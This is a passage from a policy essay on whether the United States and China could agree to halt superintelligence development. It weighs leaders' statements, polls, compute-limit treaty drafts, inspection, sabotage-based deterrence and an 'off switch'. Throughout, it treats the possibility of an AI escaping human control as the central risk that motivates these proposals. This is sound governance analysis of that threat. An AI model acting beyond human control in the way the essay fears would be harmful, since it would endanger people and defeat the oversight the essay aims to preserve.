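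The fourth premise, that leaders will come to believe in the danger, is the easiest to check. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month he told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation. In the same period he appointed an AI task force and, according to his treasury secretary, agreed with Xi on human involvement in military decisions. Trump's tone has changed, but his condition about China does not show whether he fears AI, because a leader who feared it and one who only wanted to win would both want the other side to stop.

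Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control, and China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons proposed a ban on weapons that nobody could stop. Neither statement commits China to limiting how capable its models become. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. He announced it in September 2025, about a month before thousands of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

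In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In an earlier poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. But Ipsos found people in Asia more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, and Finke notes that most countries have few polls on limiting AI development. Public concern could push the American government toward an agreement without persuading China's.

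Many of the people building these systems say they are afraid too. Scher and colleagues report that in 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026. Under the invented payoffs above, neither of them should build alone. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, which is what a player in an assurance game would say after losing trust in the others. This is evidence about companies, though, and a government may judge the odds differently.

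A country gives up little by making a statement, so better evidence would be an act that slows its own progress, such as capping the size of training runs or admitting inspectors to data centers. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which slows their progress. Investment in data centers has continued to grow. The reported pause in code-breaking work showed that the American government can get AI research stopped when it is alarmed enough, but it has made no similar request about superintelligence.

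However, leaders may keep building even if they fear an AI they could not control. In an assurance game, a state that would much prefer a mutual halt keeps building as long as its rival does. An offer to stop if the rival also stopped would distinguish fear from ambition, because a state that wanted to win would not make that offer, at least not if it expected the rival to accept. Neither side's account of the November talks mentions such an offer.

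Some people also urge leaders to race. Katzke and Futerman note that in November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe about a technology, right or wrong. He advises governments not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but expects companies that need investors to do so anyway. Advertising that makes W look larger also makes M look larger, which makes a rival's project more frightening.

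### What an agreement would have to cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how much states would have to give up to be sure that nobody built a superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it. It would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use and informants. States could continue to use the models they already had.

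The limit of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. By 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, an end to the American lead and the exposure of some secrets to inspectors. Under this limit, even a state that thought superintelligence worthless would give up many valuable models that it could have trained and controlled.

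The draft would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence, because the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run too small to need monitoring could produce an AI as capable as one from a run at the prohibited size today. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but a government that agreed to this would be letting foreigners ask its best scientists what they were working on.

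Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection. They accept Vaynman and Volpe's finding that states can best limit technologies that are easy to recognize and have few other uses, and they argue that a superintelligence project meets both conditions. It would need enormous data centers visible by satellite, and no economy depends on a system that does not exist yet. Vaynman and Volpe disagree. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they keep advanced AI in their "dead zone" for arms control.

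The dispute depends on whether a superintelligence project looks different from an ordinary AI company. At present it does not, because the companies that say they are working toward superintelligence also sell their models to millions of customers and use the same chips for both. Governments could separate the two activities, for example by keeping large training runs and the computers that serve customers or armed forces in different buildings. Katzke and Futerman suggest something similar, but admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

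Vaynman and Volpe also list conditions under which states could agree on rules for military AI. A cheater must not be able to keep a secret lead for long, the advantage from cheating must be small, and compliance must not expose valuable company secrets. Superintelligence seems to fail the second condition if governments believe that the first builder would dominate the world, but it passes if they believe that the builder would lose control and be destroyed. So whether a ban would hold depends on the fear of losing control, which was also supposed to motivate the ban. Two governments that shared this fear could manage with modest inspections. Without it, they would need inspections so thorough that they would probably refuse them.

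The parties would also have to decide when the agreement ended. Scher and colleagues expect a halt may have to last decades. Finke proposes five years, during which a new organization would work out what developers must show before the limits are relaxed. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. None of the treaties Finke compared, including the main nuclear ones, specifies in advance what achievements would end it. A test based on accidents would be easy to manipulate, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A panel of experts might be more reliable, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them. Finke therefore leaves the final decision to the members, so one government that still considered the risk too high could hold up the others until the agreement expired.

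Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty without a threat of force would last, and propose deterrence instead. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by destroying data centers. This requires no trust, and it lowers the value of building superintelligence alone because the project would probably never finish. But it works only while states can detect each other's projects and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of war under such a system as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium.

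Barnett and Scher propose that governments first build an "off switch", the laws, chip records and monitoring needed to halt AI development quickly. Building it would not commit them to a halt, so they would not first have to agree on how dangerous superintelligence is. A leader who thought the risk of losing control was 5 percent could support the switch as insurance against being wrong, while one who put the risk at 20 percent could support it in the hope of using it soon. States would still have to disclose where their chips are, which they may resist for the same reasons they resist other inspections.
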